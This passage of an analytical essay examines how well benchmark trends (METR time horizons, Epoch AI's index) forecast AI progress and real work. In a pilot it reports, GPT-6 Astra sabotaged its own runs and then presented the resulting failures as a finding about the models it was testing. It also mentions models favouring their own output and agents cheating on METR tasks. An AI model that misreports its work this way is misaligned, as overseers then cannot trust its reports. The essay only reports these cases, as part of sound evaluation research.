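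The two task sets are linked by the tasks they share and by 14 systems that METR measured on both, out of the 33 with earlier estimates. METR kept its old figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of rerunning them. With those figures included, the doubling time since 2019 was 196 days on either set, partly because the oldest points are identical. For systems since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old set and 131 on the new one. METR moved to different testing software at the same time, but found that this explained only a small part of the changes. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the two sets measure slightly different quantities.

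METR updated its task set again in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones. In one task, AI systems had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Time horizons are still measured in human working time, but a system that is good at programming and poor at this kind of design could get a shorter one just because the mixture of tasks changed. Anyone who forecasts a time horizon for 2027 therefore has to say which task set counts and how to judge the forecast if METR no longer runs that set.

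### How an index joins benchmarks

A capability index is meant to survive these replacements. In the version that Ho and colleagues published, each score depends on three quantities:

score of system m on benchmark b = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−αᵦ(Cₘ − Dᵦ))

Cₘ is the system's capability, Dᵦ is the benchmark's difficulty, and αᵦ is how steeply scores rise as capability increases. This is a form of item-response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who took different exams. It normally uses answers to individual questions, but Ho and colleagues used overall benchmark scores because many developers don't publish those answers.

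Nobody knows the capabilities or the difficulties beforehand, and neither can be worked out alone, since a score of 73% could come from a strong system or an easy test. Systems that have taken more than one benchmark provide the missing information. Here is an invented example in which every α is 1:

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 50% | – |
| System B | 73% | 27% |
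| System C | – | 50% |

If the easy benchmark's difficulty is set at 0, A's capability is 0 and B's is 1. B scores 27% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 2, one unit above B's capability. C scores 50% on it, so C's capability is also 2. The index can therefore place C two units ahead of A, even though they have no test in common.

The whole comparison depends on B. If a better setup had let B score 50% on the hard benchmark, that benchmark's difficulty would be 1 and C's capability would also be 1, even though nobody had retested C. The real index has many more links, but Ho and colleagues still had only 1,324 scores for 179 systems and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They chose the values that best fit all the scores at once. Doubling every gap between capability and difficulty while halving every steepness α would give the same predicted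 scores, so they fixed the scale by setting one benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its steepness to 1.

The difficulty of new benchmarks is the hardest to estimate. If the best system scores 5%, the benchmark's estimated difficulty is 2.9 units above that system's capability when α is 1, but only 1 unit above it when α is 3. Leading systems had been improving by 0.55 units a year, so reaching 50% would take more than five years in the first case and less than two in the second. Ho and colleagues warned in December 2025 that they had probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. FrontierMath Tier 4 was among the hardest on their scale, and it was saturated nine months later. Progress in mathematics may also have been unusually fast, so the overestimate may not fully explain why the benchmark was saturated so soon.

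The choice of benchmarks also affects the index. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than expected from their overall capability and worse on one that requires understanding images, while some Gemini models did the opposite. Adding coding tests would therefore tend to raise Claude models relative to Gemini ones. Even splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding information.

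### Backtesting on a revised index

Epoch AI refits its index whenever new results arrive, so a system's score can change slightly even if nobody retests it. When Epoch AI backtested eight curves for AI progress, it refitted each curve at each past date but took all the scores from a single, later version of the index. The score for a system from mid-2024 could therefore depend partly on benchmarks and systems that did not exist at the time. The consumption-wealth ratio, a stock-market predictor, had the same look-ahead problem because its coefficients were estimated from the whole sample.

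Suppose a system scores 98% on the hardest benchmark available. Given a small measurement error, its capability could be anywhere from about 3 to 5 units above that benchmark's difficulty. A year later, evaluators test it on a harder benchmark and estimate its capability at 4.5 units above the old one. A backtest run after that would start from 4.5, while a forecaster working before the harder test would have had to guess within that range.

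The time-horizon data in Epoch AI's test have a similar problem. The first forecasts use data up to January 2024, but METR first published time horizons in March 2025, and the values for GPT-4 come from the January 2026 task set.

The effect may be small, since Epoch AI describes the usual revisions as slight. They are probably largest for the newest systems at any date, because those have the fewest scores, and a trend forecast depends heavily on its latest points. A test that used only what forecasters could have known would need to:

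1. Record when each benchmark score became public, which can be well after the system came out.
2. Refit the index at each past date, using only the scores public by then.
3. State the forecast in terms that survive a change of scale, such as how far the next leader will be ahead of GPT-5, as a multiple of GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
4. Decide in advance which later version of the index will supply the outcome.

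Ho and colleagues ran a simpler check. They extended the trend from September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated the following year's scores. They deliberately chose a date just before reasoning models appeared, which made this a severe test of a straight-line trend. But they don't describe reconstructing the scores as they stood in 2024, so a forecaster working then might have made a larger error.

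### Are the units equal?

Gregory Lewis, a critic of time horizons whom Nguyen and Fithian cite in their reanalysis of METR's data, raises the more basic objection that no measure of AI capability has equal units, as temperature does. An increase of ten degrees Celsius is the same amount of warming whatever the starting temperature. He argues that without such units, questions such as whether AI progress is speeding up may have no definite answer.

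The size of a unit on a capability index depends on the assumed curve. In the first table above, rising from 50% to 73% and from 88% to 95% each count as one unit only because of the logistic formula. A different S-curve could fit the scores about as well and space the systems differently. Lewis accepts that changing the curve would hardly alter the overall picture. He is more worried that people design benchmarks to separate the latest systems. By his estimate, benchmarks from 2024 onward are about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, and many test mathematics and coding, where reasoning models are strongest. Some of the apparent acceleration in 2024 could therefore come from the change of tests.

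The index data don't rule out this explanation. Ho and colleagues found that growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024, several months before the first reasoning models appeared. Their method for detecting such breaks also gave a false alarm in 38% of simulations with steady progress.

Time horizons have a natural unit, but Lewis thinks that treating equal numbers of hours as equal amounts of capability gives absurd results. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes after METR's correction, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. By that measure, the 426-minute gain from a single update would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. He suggests that the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty, which would make doublings a more natural unit than hours.

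Epoch AI's guide to the index describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should, in theory, be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis disputes this assumption, and the guide gives no argument for it. Nguyen and Fithian offer firmer support for time horizons, because human working time is measured independently of AI results and a system's horizon is estimated without using release dates. The exponential growth is therefore a finding about the data, not an assumption of the method. But they also found that gains come more easily between 2 and 30 minutes, so using human time as the unit makes the numbers easier to interpret without making the steps equal.

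The best reply is that many forecasts don't need equal units. If AI first completes half of month-long tasks in June 2028, that date is the same whether the chart uses hours, doublings or any other scale that keeps the systems in the same order. This defense doesn't work for claims about acceleration, because stretching a scale can add or remove a bend in the trend line.

The choice of scale still affects the date a forecast gives, but forecasters can test that choice like any other part of a model. On METR's January 2026 figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes nine months later. If the horizon keeps growing by the same number of minutes each month, it reaches a working month in about 2053. If it keeps doubling at the same rate, it gets there in mid-2027. For April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, constant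 growth in minutes predicts a horizon of about 7.5 hours, and constant doubling predicts about 12. METR's interval for Mythos Preview was 8.5 to 55 hours, which includes only the doubling forecast.

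## Do gains on benchmarks predict gains in real work?

A benchmark-based forecast usually makes two claims, that scores will stay on trend and that they show what AI can do outside the benchmark. The second can fail even if the first holds. For example, OpenAI worked with hundreds of experts to build GDPval, a benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 matched the human experts soon after GDPval came out, while AI's economic effects remained small. Someone who had correctly predicted that score could still have been wrong about jobs. Forecasts can also err in the other direction. Respondents to AI Digest's survey were roughly right about benchmarks but greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue.

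### How benchmark tasks differ from real ones

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that time horizons measure success on contrived software tasks and are almost no guide to wider automation. Much of his evidence comes from METR's own papers. A computer must be able to score every task, which excludes a lot of work where people disagree about what a good result is. The tasks don't involve dealing with other people or AI agents. They rarely involve limited resources or serious consequences for a single mistake, and nothing changes in the background while the system works. METR's researchers rated their tasks on 16 such "messiness" factors, and no system they tested in 2025 succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half.

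Witkin thinks METR should have made that its main result. The figure dates from when the best time horizon was only about 50 minutes, so it is too old to show what AI can do now. But METR accepts the general point, and says in its guide to time horizons that it also found AI performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

A company could also greatly overestimate a system by reading a five-hour time horizon as five hours of its own staff's work. METR mostly timed people who were new to the task, and it recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. On some real problems from METR's own software, the engineers who maintained that software were 5 to 18 times faster than outsiders. At those ratios, an experienced employee would finish a task listed at five hours in between 17 minutes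 and an hour.

### Epoch AI's attempts to automate its own work

In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tested AI on three tasks from his job. Claude Code built a web interface for an economic model, but many of the model's predictions came out wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article, but after about forty comments it still had so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again. ChatGPT Atlas copied the text of an article to a newsletter platform but made up the footnotes. Ho gave AI a 5% to 10% chance of managing each task by the end of 2026. He could use METR's trend to help forecast progress on the web interface task, but he knew of no trend to extend for writing articles.

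Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, expanded the experiment to some of Epoch AI's regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They graded the results by the standards they would apply to an employee, using a list of requirements for each task. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task to AI. The best two of six models averaged 65%.

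In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six newer models. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capability index, met the employee standard on any task.

| Test | Model | Capability index | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 65% |
| October | GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 65% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Roughly tied with GPT-6.2 Astra | 82% |
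| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2 | 65% |

Judging by the index alone, the two November models should have done about equally well, but they were 17 points apart. One possible reason is that the index combines different strengths into a single number. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives separate scores for the October models. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167 in software engineering. But the two October models scored the same on Epoch AI's work despite their different strengths, so this can't be the whole explanation.

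An AI that scores 65% may not be able to do 65% of the job, because the requirements it meets may be the easy ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the response length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or sent back all of these tasks if a person had submitted them.

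The all-or-nothing standard also makes progress hard to see until it is nearly complete. Suppose a task has 20 requirements, and a model meets each one independently with the same probability:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 82% | 1.9% |
| 97% | 54% |

Real requirements aren't independent, but the pattern is probably similar. A model can improve a lot while completing almost no tasks, then start completing many within a short time. Epoch AI has already dropped one basic chart-making task from the collection because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. The partial scores are therefore more useful for forecasting than the fact that every model failed.

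In November the models did worst on parts of the work that required research judgement. They reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, so Epoch AI can't easily save money by having them do the grading.

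### Tasks that need judgement

METR's November 2026 update added tasks of this kind from AI research. AI systems had to design evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The systems also had to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people, according to Newsroom America, relaying a report by MIT Technology Review. On tasks whose answers a computer can check, progress continued along an exponential trend.

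Developers can't easily reward a system for good decisions, such as which research direction to pursue, because success is vague and may take months to confirm. This would explain why the same system can write excellent code but design a useless evaluation.

A result of zero is evidence of a gap between the two kinds of work, but it gives little indication of how fast the gap is changing. METR's staff could have rejected every design at both dates even if the designs had gone from hopeless to almost useful over the year. The philosophy task is better for tracking progress because it can show AI systems getting closer to human performance before they match it. Both tasks are narrow samples of judgement, so a poor score on them doesn't show that AI would do badly at, say, managing a project.

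### Company data and time horizons

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based time horizons with OpenAI's and Google's data on AI use inside the companies. The OpenAI data came from *Research acceleration* (2026), and the Google data came from the company's description of its Gemini 4 Argon model. At 80% success, the horizons that benchmarks implied for the same models were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those from Google's.

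Naam also gives ratios of 133 and 177, but these compare the companies' figures with the best AI available on 1 September, which he estimates had a time horizon of 26.7 hours. Dividing 26.7 hours by these ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. If the ratios of 33 and 41 are based on the same internal figures, the benchmark horizon for the companies' own models was a little over six hours.

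Naam estimated the 26.7 hours by converting scores on Epoch AI's index into METR time horizons, and it is much higher than METR's own trend would suggest. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% time horizon of about 70 minutes in February 2026. If the horizon had doubled every 3.6 months, METR's latest estimate, it would have reached about 4.4 hours by September. The ratios would then be about 22 and 29, which are still very large, rather than 133 and 177.

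METR and OpenAI also measure task length differently. METR's times come mostly from people new to the task, while OpenAI bases its categories on how long a task takes its own researchers. If those researchers are 5 to 18 times faster than outsiders, as METR's engineers were, this difference alone would shrink the ratios of 33 and 41 to between about 2 and 8. The 5-to-18 range comes from a few problems in one organization's software, so it is only a rough guide.

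Some real tasks also fail no matter how good the AI is, which makes an 80% success threshold a fragile basis for comparing benchmarks with real work. A researcher might ask an agent to test an idea that doesn't work, or give it access to the wrong files. Suppose this happens to 15% of tasks of every length. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, the agent then has to succeed at 94% of the rest (0.80 ÷ 0.85). On the curve that METR fitted to Opus 4.6, this would cut the 80% time horizon from about 70 minutes to 7. The 50% horizon would only roughly halve, from about 12 hours to between 6 and 7.

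OpenAI's data also allow a rough comparison of 50% horizons. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. If success falls with task length about as gradually as it did for Opus 4.6, the internal 50% horizon was a little over two hours. METR estimated a horizon about five times as long, 11.3 hours, for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, when cheating counted as failure. OpenAI's newer internal models would presumably do better on METR's tasks, so the true ratio is probably higher than five.

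These internal figures can be reconciled with OpenAI's other statements. In September, in an earlier report also called *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On the same gradual curve, a system with a two-hour horizon would succeed at nearly one in five tasks lasting 24 working hours. It could do some of these tasks but would be far too unreliable to work on them unsupervised.

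Naam is right that METR's time horizons greatly overstate the length of task that companies can reliably delegate to AI. But his ratios don't isolate the gap between benchmarks and real work, because they also reflect differences in how human time was measured, tasks were chosen and failures were counted.

### Paid projects

"Remote Labor Index" (Mazeika et al., October 2025) gives stronger evidence that benchmark progress carries over to real work. It tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects from 23 fields, and people judge how often a client would find the AI's work at least as good as a professional's. The best agent, Manus, met that standard on 2.5% of projects. The marketing newsletter AiBL took this as a sign that little had changed since 2023. Nearly half of the failures were below professional quality, and about a third were incomplete or malformed.

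Thirteen months later, Anthropic's "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (November 2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this gain alone establishes that Fable 5.2 can handle work that AI could not do before.

Gains on Epoch AI's index accompanied much of this improvement. GPT-5 scored 150 on the index and 1.7% on the freelance projects, while GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and about 21%. The index was therefore a good guide to the direction of change over a year. It can still be a poor guide to which of two current models is better at a particular job, because their scores usually differ by only a few points, which matters less than their different strengths.

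Freelance projects are real work that is easy to turn into a benchmark, because the client has to explain the job to a stranger and the freelancer hands over a finished product. The freelancer is much like the person with little background knowledge whom METR describes, and very different from someone who has spent years at a company. The index is also a fixed set of tasks, so developers can train systems on similar ones.

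A different model sometimes comes first on other tests based on jobs. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 206 difficult tasks in fields such as finance, law and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%, the reverse of their order on Epoch AI's work. Safety filters blocked some attempts, which lowered both scores. Even so, the best score rose by more than half in less than a month, from the 12% that Opus 5.5 scored when the test came out on 1 November.

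AI is also improving well beyond specialist work. Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) collected more than 17,000 evaluations from workers who judged AI on tasks from their own occupations. The evaluations covered about 3,000 text-only tasks from the US Department of Labor's list. AI did well and was improving quickly across a wide range of them. The researchers found little sign of sudden jumps confined to a few kinds of task.

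In all these tests, AI does the whole task, but much real use involves a person working with AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to speed up a script for training a model. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot with one easily scored task, but it shows that a better model can save people a lot of time even if it can't do the job alone.

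### Does the gap stay the same?

If AI's time horizon for real work is always a fixed fraction of its benchmark horizon, a forecaster can correct for the difference with a simple delay:

delay = doubling time × log₂(benchmark horizon ÷ real-work horizon)

A ratio of 33 is about five doublings. If both horizons double every four months, the horizon on real work is about 20 months behind the one on benchmarks. A forecaster doesn't need to know the ratio very accurately, since using 20 instead of 33 would make the forecast only about three months too early.

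A growing gap causes much larger forecast errors. The table uses Naam's ratio for OpenAI and invented doubling times to show how long each horizon would take to reach a working month (167 hours) at 80% success.

| | Starting horizon | Doubling time | Time to reach a working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks | 6.6 h | 4 months | 1.6 years |
| Real work, constant gap | 12 min | 4 months | 3.2 years |
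| Real work, growing gap | 12 min | 7 months | 5.7 years |

A forecaster can estimate the gap between benchmark performance and performance in real work from one good comparison, provided the gap is constant. If it changes over time, the forecaster needs at least two comparisons, far enough apart to measure the rate of change. Any error in that rate has a larger effect the further ahead the forecast goes.

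Some of the gaps look roughly constant. Time horizons are much shorter for visual computer tasks than for software, but Epoch AI notes that both have grown by about two doublings a year. Errors in the human completion times also seem to affect the estimated length of the horizons more than their growth rate. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time hardly changed, but a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

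Witkin disagrees that the errors are constant. He expects specialists to save more time on long tasks than on short ones, which would make the true trend flatter. If specialists still took a minute on one-minute tasks but only a fifth of the stated time on 16-hour tasks, the growth from one to the other would be 7.6 doublings instead of 9.9, and a seven-month doubling time would become about nine months. That would matter for a forecast, but less than the change in METR's own estimates since 2025.

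Naam argues that the gap is growing quickly, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends implied. But over only four months, a four-month doubling time and a seven-month one produce growth that differs by less than half a doubling. If OpenAI's readings were as uncertain as METR's, noise could easily hide or create such a difference. OpenAI also reported in September that its staff were giving agents increasingly complex tasks. If two-hour tasks in October were harder for AI than two-hour tasks in June, the internal horizon would rise more slowly than benchmark trends implied, even if the agents improved as fast as the benchmarks suggested.

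A better reason to expect a growing gap in some kinds of work is that the acceleration Epoch AI found may be limited to work that is easy to check. If so, benchmark scores have risen faster since 2024 than AI's ability to do other work. METR's results on judgement tasks are consistent with this, but they don't yet show a trend. The Remote Labor Index is evidence against a growing gap in self-contained projects, where AI's success rate rose from almost zero to two in five in about a year.

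The data suggest that the gap between benchmarks and real work changes over time, and does so differently for different kinds of work. Epoch AI's repeated tests are a promising way to measure this, but it is hard to extrapolate from the early results. If the October and November scores are comparable, Anthropic's best model gained 17 points on these tests within a month, while OpenAI's gained none.

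## Where does the comparison between stock returns and AI progress fail?

No published study appears to explicitly apply Welch and Goyal's design to AI benchmarks. The closest is Epoch AI's comparison of eight growth curves on later data. Treating the stock-market result as a warning about AI therefore relies on an analogy, which holds better in some respects than in others.

### Noise and trends

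Stock returns vary so much that investors need about 54 years of data to be fairly sure that shares do better than short-term government debt. The equity premium averages 4.85% a year with a standard deviation of 17.79%, and it takes that long for the average to be two standard errors above zero. AI measures are much smoother. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The 90% interval for a leading model's score is usually three to five points wide, so one year is enough to show that the best score is rising.

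But a strong trend also makes a close fit easy to get. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) simulated pairs of unrelated random walks, each 50 values long. In a random walk, each value is the previous one plus a random step. A test at the 5% level should have given a false positive for about 5% of pairs, but it gave one for about three-quarters. When Granger and Newbold used five unrelated random walks to explain a sixth, the false-positive rate was 96% and the average adjusted R² was 0.59.

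This happens because the steps in a random walk add up. Each series can drift a long way from its starting point and stay there, and two series that drift at the same time look related. The standard test treats every value as new evidence, although most of each value carries over from the one before.

Steady growth has the same effect. If two unrelated quantities both rise by one unit a year for ten years, each with its own random noise (a standard deviation of one unit), a regression of one on the other will have an R² of about 0.8.

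Granger and Newbold recommended fitting models to the changes in a series as well as to its levels. In their simulations, this cut the false-positive rate for pairs of random walks to 8%. They also cited a regression of British consumption from 1947 to 1962 on the money stock and autonomous expenditure (spending that doesn't depend on current income). Its adjusted R² was 0.99 on the levels and −0.03 on the yearly changes.

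Training compute, research spending and benchmark scores have all risen for years, so any one of them will seem to explain the others. The case that compute drives capability would be stronger if capability grew unusually fast in the years when compute did. Similarly, a high R² on a chart of time horizons against release dates shows that horizons have grown fairly steadily so far, but it is weak evidence about whether they will continue to.

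### What is the AI equivalent of the historical average?

AI progress looks less noisy than stock returns partly because the comparison is between the level of an AI index and yearly changes in the stock market. The level of the stock market also has a strong trend. If annual premiums were independent, with the average and standard deviation above, a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the accumulated premium over 134 years would typically have an R² of about 0.93, even though it couldn't be used to tell good years from bad ones.

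Welch and Goyal's baseline forecast for next year's premium is the past average. This amounts to a trend forecast, because it extends the market's present level at the average past rate. An AI trend forecast therefore corresponds to the baseline in the finance tests, not to the dividend yield or the other predictors that failed. The AI counterpart of the dividend yield would be a signal that is supposed to predict when progress will be unusually fast or slow, such as a jump in spending. If the finance result carried over exactly, those signals would fail and the plain trend would be hard to beat.

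Here is how the choice of baseline affects one real case. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later, had one of about 12. A trend forecast for the later date is:

forecast = 5 hours × 2^(2.5 ÷ doubling time in months)

Horizons grow by multiplication, so it makes sense to measure the error in doublings, as log₂(12 ÷ forecast).

| Forecast | Time horizon | Error in doublings | Squared error | Out-of-sample R² against "no change" |
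|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 h | 1.26 | 1.60 | 0 |
| Seven-month doubling time | 6.4 h | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Four-month doubling time | 7.7 h | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.74 |

Both trends gave forecasts that were too low, but both easily beat a forecast of no change. A trend is a harder baseline to beat. The four-month trend has an R² of 0.50 when the seven-month trend is the baseline, and the reverse comparison gives an R² of about −1. The seven-month trend's forecast of 6.4 hours therefore counts as a success against "no change" but a failure against the four-month trend.

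One result can't show which trend is better, especially as the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's horizon was 5.3 to 66 hours. "No change" was the best of the three forecasts if the true horizon was below 5.7 hours, the seven-month trend was best if it was between 5.7 and 7 hours, and the four-month trend was best if it was above 7 hours.

METR's January 2026 figures allow the same comparison for three earlier steps between leading systems, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes. The table shows growth in doublings.

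| New system | Months since the previous one | Actual growth | Seven-month trend | Four-month trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.7 | 1.01 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5 | 3.7 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.6 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.5 | 1.26 | 0.36 | 0.63 |

The seven-month trend was too low at all four steps, while the four-month trend was too low at two and too high at two. Across the four steps, the four-month trend has an R² of 0.42 against the seven-month one, which would be extraordinary in finance. But this result depends on look-ahead information. METR's published doubling time was seven months when o3 came out in April 2025, and the four-month figure came later, from data that included most of these systems.

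The choice of dates also biases the test toward the faster trend, because each step ends on the day a new leading system came out. Records rise in jumps, so they are further below the trend just before a release than just after it. A fairer test would use dates fixed in advance, such as the end of every quarter.

A forecaster in early 2026 could have chosen an even faster trend. METR's January update gave a doubling time of 89 days for systems released since 2024, which implies about 9 hours for Opus 4.6. This forecast is the closest of all, but it is based on the shortest record. On METR's older task set, the doubling time for the same period was 109 days.

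Some evidence suggests that the AI trend is easier to beat than the average equity premium. Epoch AI's split between reasoning models and other models beat a single line on three of four measures, though with hindsight. So the finance result doesn't carry over exactly, but it does suggest testing any more elaborate forecast of AI progress against the trend that forecasters had already published.

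### Traders and developers

People react to forecasts in both fields, usually with opposite effects. *Efficient Market Hypothesis and Forecasting* (Timmermann and Granger, 2002) argues that a stable pattern in returns is unlikely to last, because investors who find it change prices by trading on it. Suppose shares normally return 5% a year, and a reliable predictor shows that a share priced at $100 will be worth $110 next year. Investors who know this will buy until the price is about $105, which brings next year's return back to roughly 5%. The predictor still forecasts the share's value correctly, but it no longer predicts an unusual return.

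UC San Diego's *Getting an Edge in today's Financial Markets is Possible* describes investment companies that used helicopters to survey oil reserves, hoping to predict how much oil would be released and how prices would respond. The advantage lasted only until other companies copied them. McLean and Pontiff's finding that predictors' returns fell further after publication fits this pattern.

Nobody can profit from a benchmark forecast in a way that cancels out the predicted rise in scores. A forecast of fast AI progress is more likely to help bring about that progress than to prevent it. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, an observation about how quickly computer chips were improving that became a shared plan for the industry. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up. Optimistic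 AI forecasts can similarly attract money and researchers, but a target only helps if developers can find a way to meet it.

Forecasts can also slow progress. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR's time-horizon chart has presumably persuaded many people to expect high returns from AI investment, but it has also encouraged calls to slow AI development, including from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders.

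When traders erase a pattern in stock returns, a later out-of-sample test like Welch and Goyal's shows that the predictor has failed. The same test would not detect the problem that arises when developers target a benchmark, because its scores can stay on trend while they become a worse guide to other abilities. To detect that, a forecaster would have to check the prediction against tasks that developers weren't targeting.

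Chasing benchmark scores can distort the predictor as well as the target. Sarma and colleagues report that Meta submitted a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to the LM Arena leaderboard that was tuned for conversational style and differed substantially from the public model. Pimpale and colleagues used ratings from this leaderboard, formerly called Chatbot Arena, to forecast scores on other benchmarks. Tuning a model to please voters would raise such a forecast without making the model any better at programming.

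A measure used to limit development could be distorted in the other direction. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. They would not cross a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behavior. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarizes a December reply by Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, who was concerned that developers could change the measured loss through how they set up training or format the test, and that a limit could push them toward reinforcement learning, whose effects pretraining loss doesn't measure. Their models could then improve while the loss stayed within the limit, so a forecast based on loss would underestimate progress.

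### How much do known causes help?

AI has progressed partly because developers have been spending more, using more computing power and finding better algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

Knowing what drives AI progress can help a forecaster adjust to news. Suppose that training compute grows fourfold a year and that capability rises with the logarithm of the product of compute and software efficiency. With software efficiency growing sixfold a year, the product grows 24-fold. If a chip shortage cut the growth of compute to twofold, the product would grow 12-fold, and capability would rise at log 12 ÷ log 24, or 78%, of its old rate. A seven-month doubling time would become about nine months. A forecaster with only a trend line would have to wait for the slowdown to appear in benchmark scores.

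The explanation is weaker than it looks, though, because Ho and colleagues calculated the rate of software progress from the capability trend itself. They combined the trend with data on compute and attributed to software whatever compute didn't explain. This is a reasonable way to divide up past progress, but the resulting estimate can't be independent evidence that the trend will continue. If capability slowed next year for an unknown reason, the same method would produce a lower estimate of software progress.

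A known cause can also stop being the main one. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that pretraining loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. The figures that oaoage gives from his article show how much this can matter. (Lower loss is better, and the scores are from Anthropic's version of the capability index.)

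| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, although GPT-4.5 should have been clearly the strongest of the four models judging by loss alone. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their index scores were 130, 133 and 140.

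Something similar happened to the dividend-price ratio when stock buybacks became more common. Both predictors had a sensible causal explanation but became less useful when another way to produce the same outcome became available.

Economists had theories for many of the other predictors that failed, so a plausible cause is not enough to make a predictor reliable. Granger and Newbold complained that economic theories often include the right variables but are imprecise about how long one takes to affect another. AI forecasters likewise have no theory for predicting how many months extra spending takes to lengthen time horizons, or by how much.

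Sarma and colleagues consider trends in compute and investment robust signals, but they consider specific predictions of AI timelines unreliable. They describe compute as "necessary but not sufficient" for capability. The uncertainty remains even with close access to a developer. When METR studied the recent acceleration at Anthropic, much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it.

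The AI trend has known causes, so it is very unlikely to be a statistical accident, which was a serious possibility for many stock-market predictors. Knowing the causes helps much less in predicting whether the trend's slope will change.

### How many independent observations are there?

Welch and Goyal had 134 annual returns, while METR's time-horizon trend relied on 17 record-setting systems with the old task set and 11 in the January 2026 version. Most of the many thousands of individual attempts behind those points add little, because another attempt at the same task usually repeats the earlier result. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if repeated attempts were independent, a system would either always succeed or always fail on about 60% of the tasks it tried. The actual figure was 83%.

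All the systems also take the same tests. METR (2026) says that its roughly 230 tasks come from about 80 families of similar tasks, and considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty in its results. If the four-hour tasks were unusually easy for AI, METR would overestimate the horizon of every system that reached that level, and adding more systems wouldn't correct the error.

Different measures of AI progress also overlap. Epoch AI found that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024, six months after growth in Epoch's own index did. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, so they are better counted as one break than as two.

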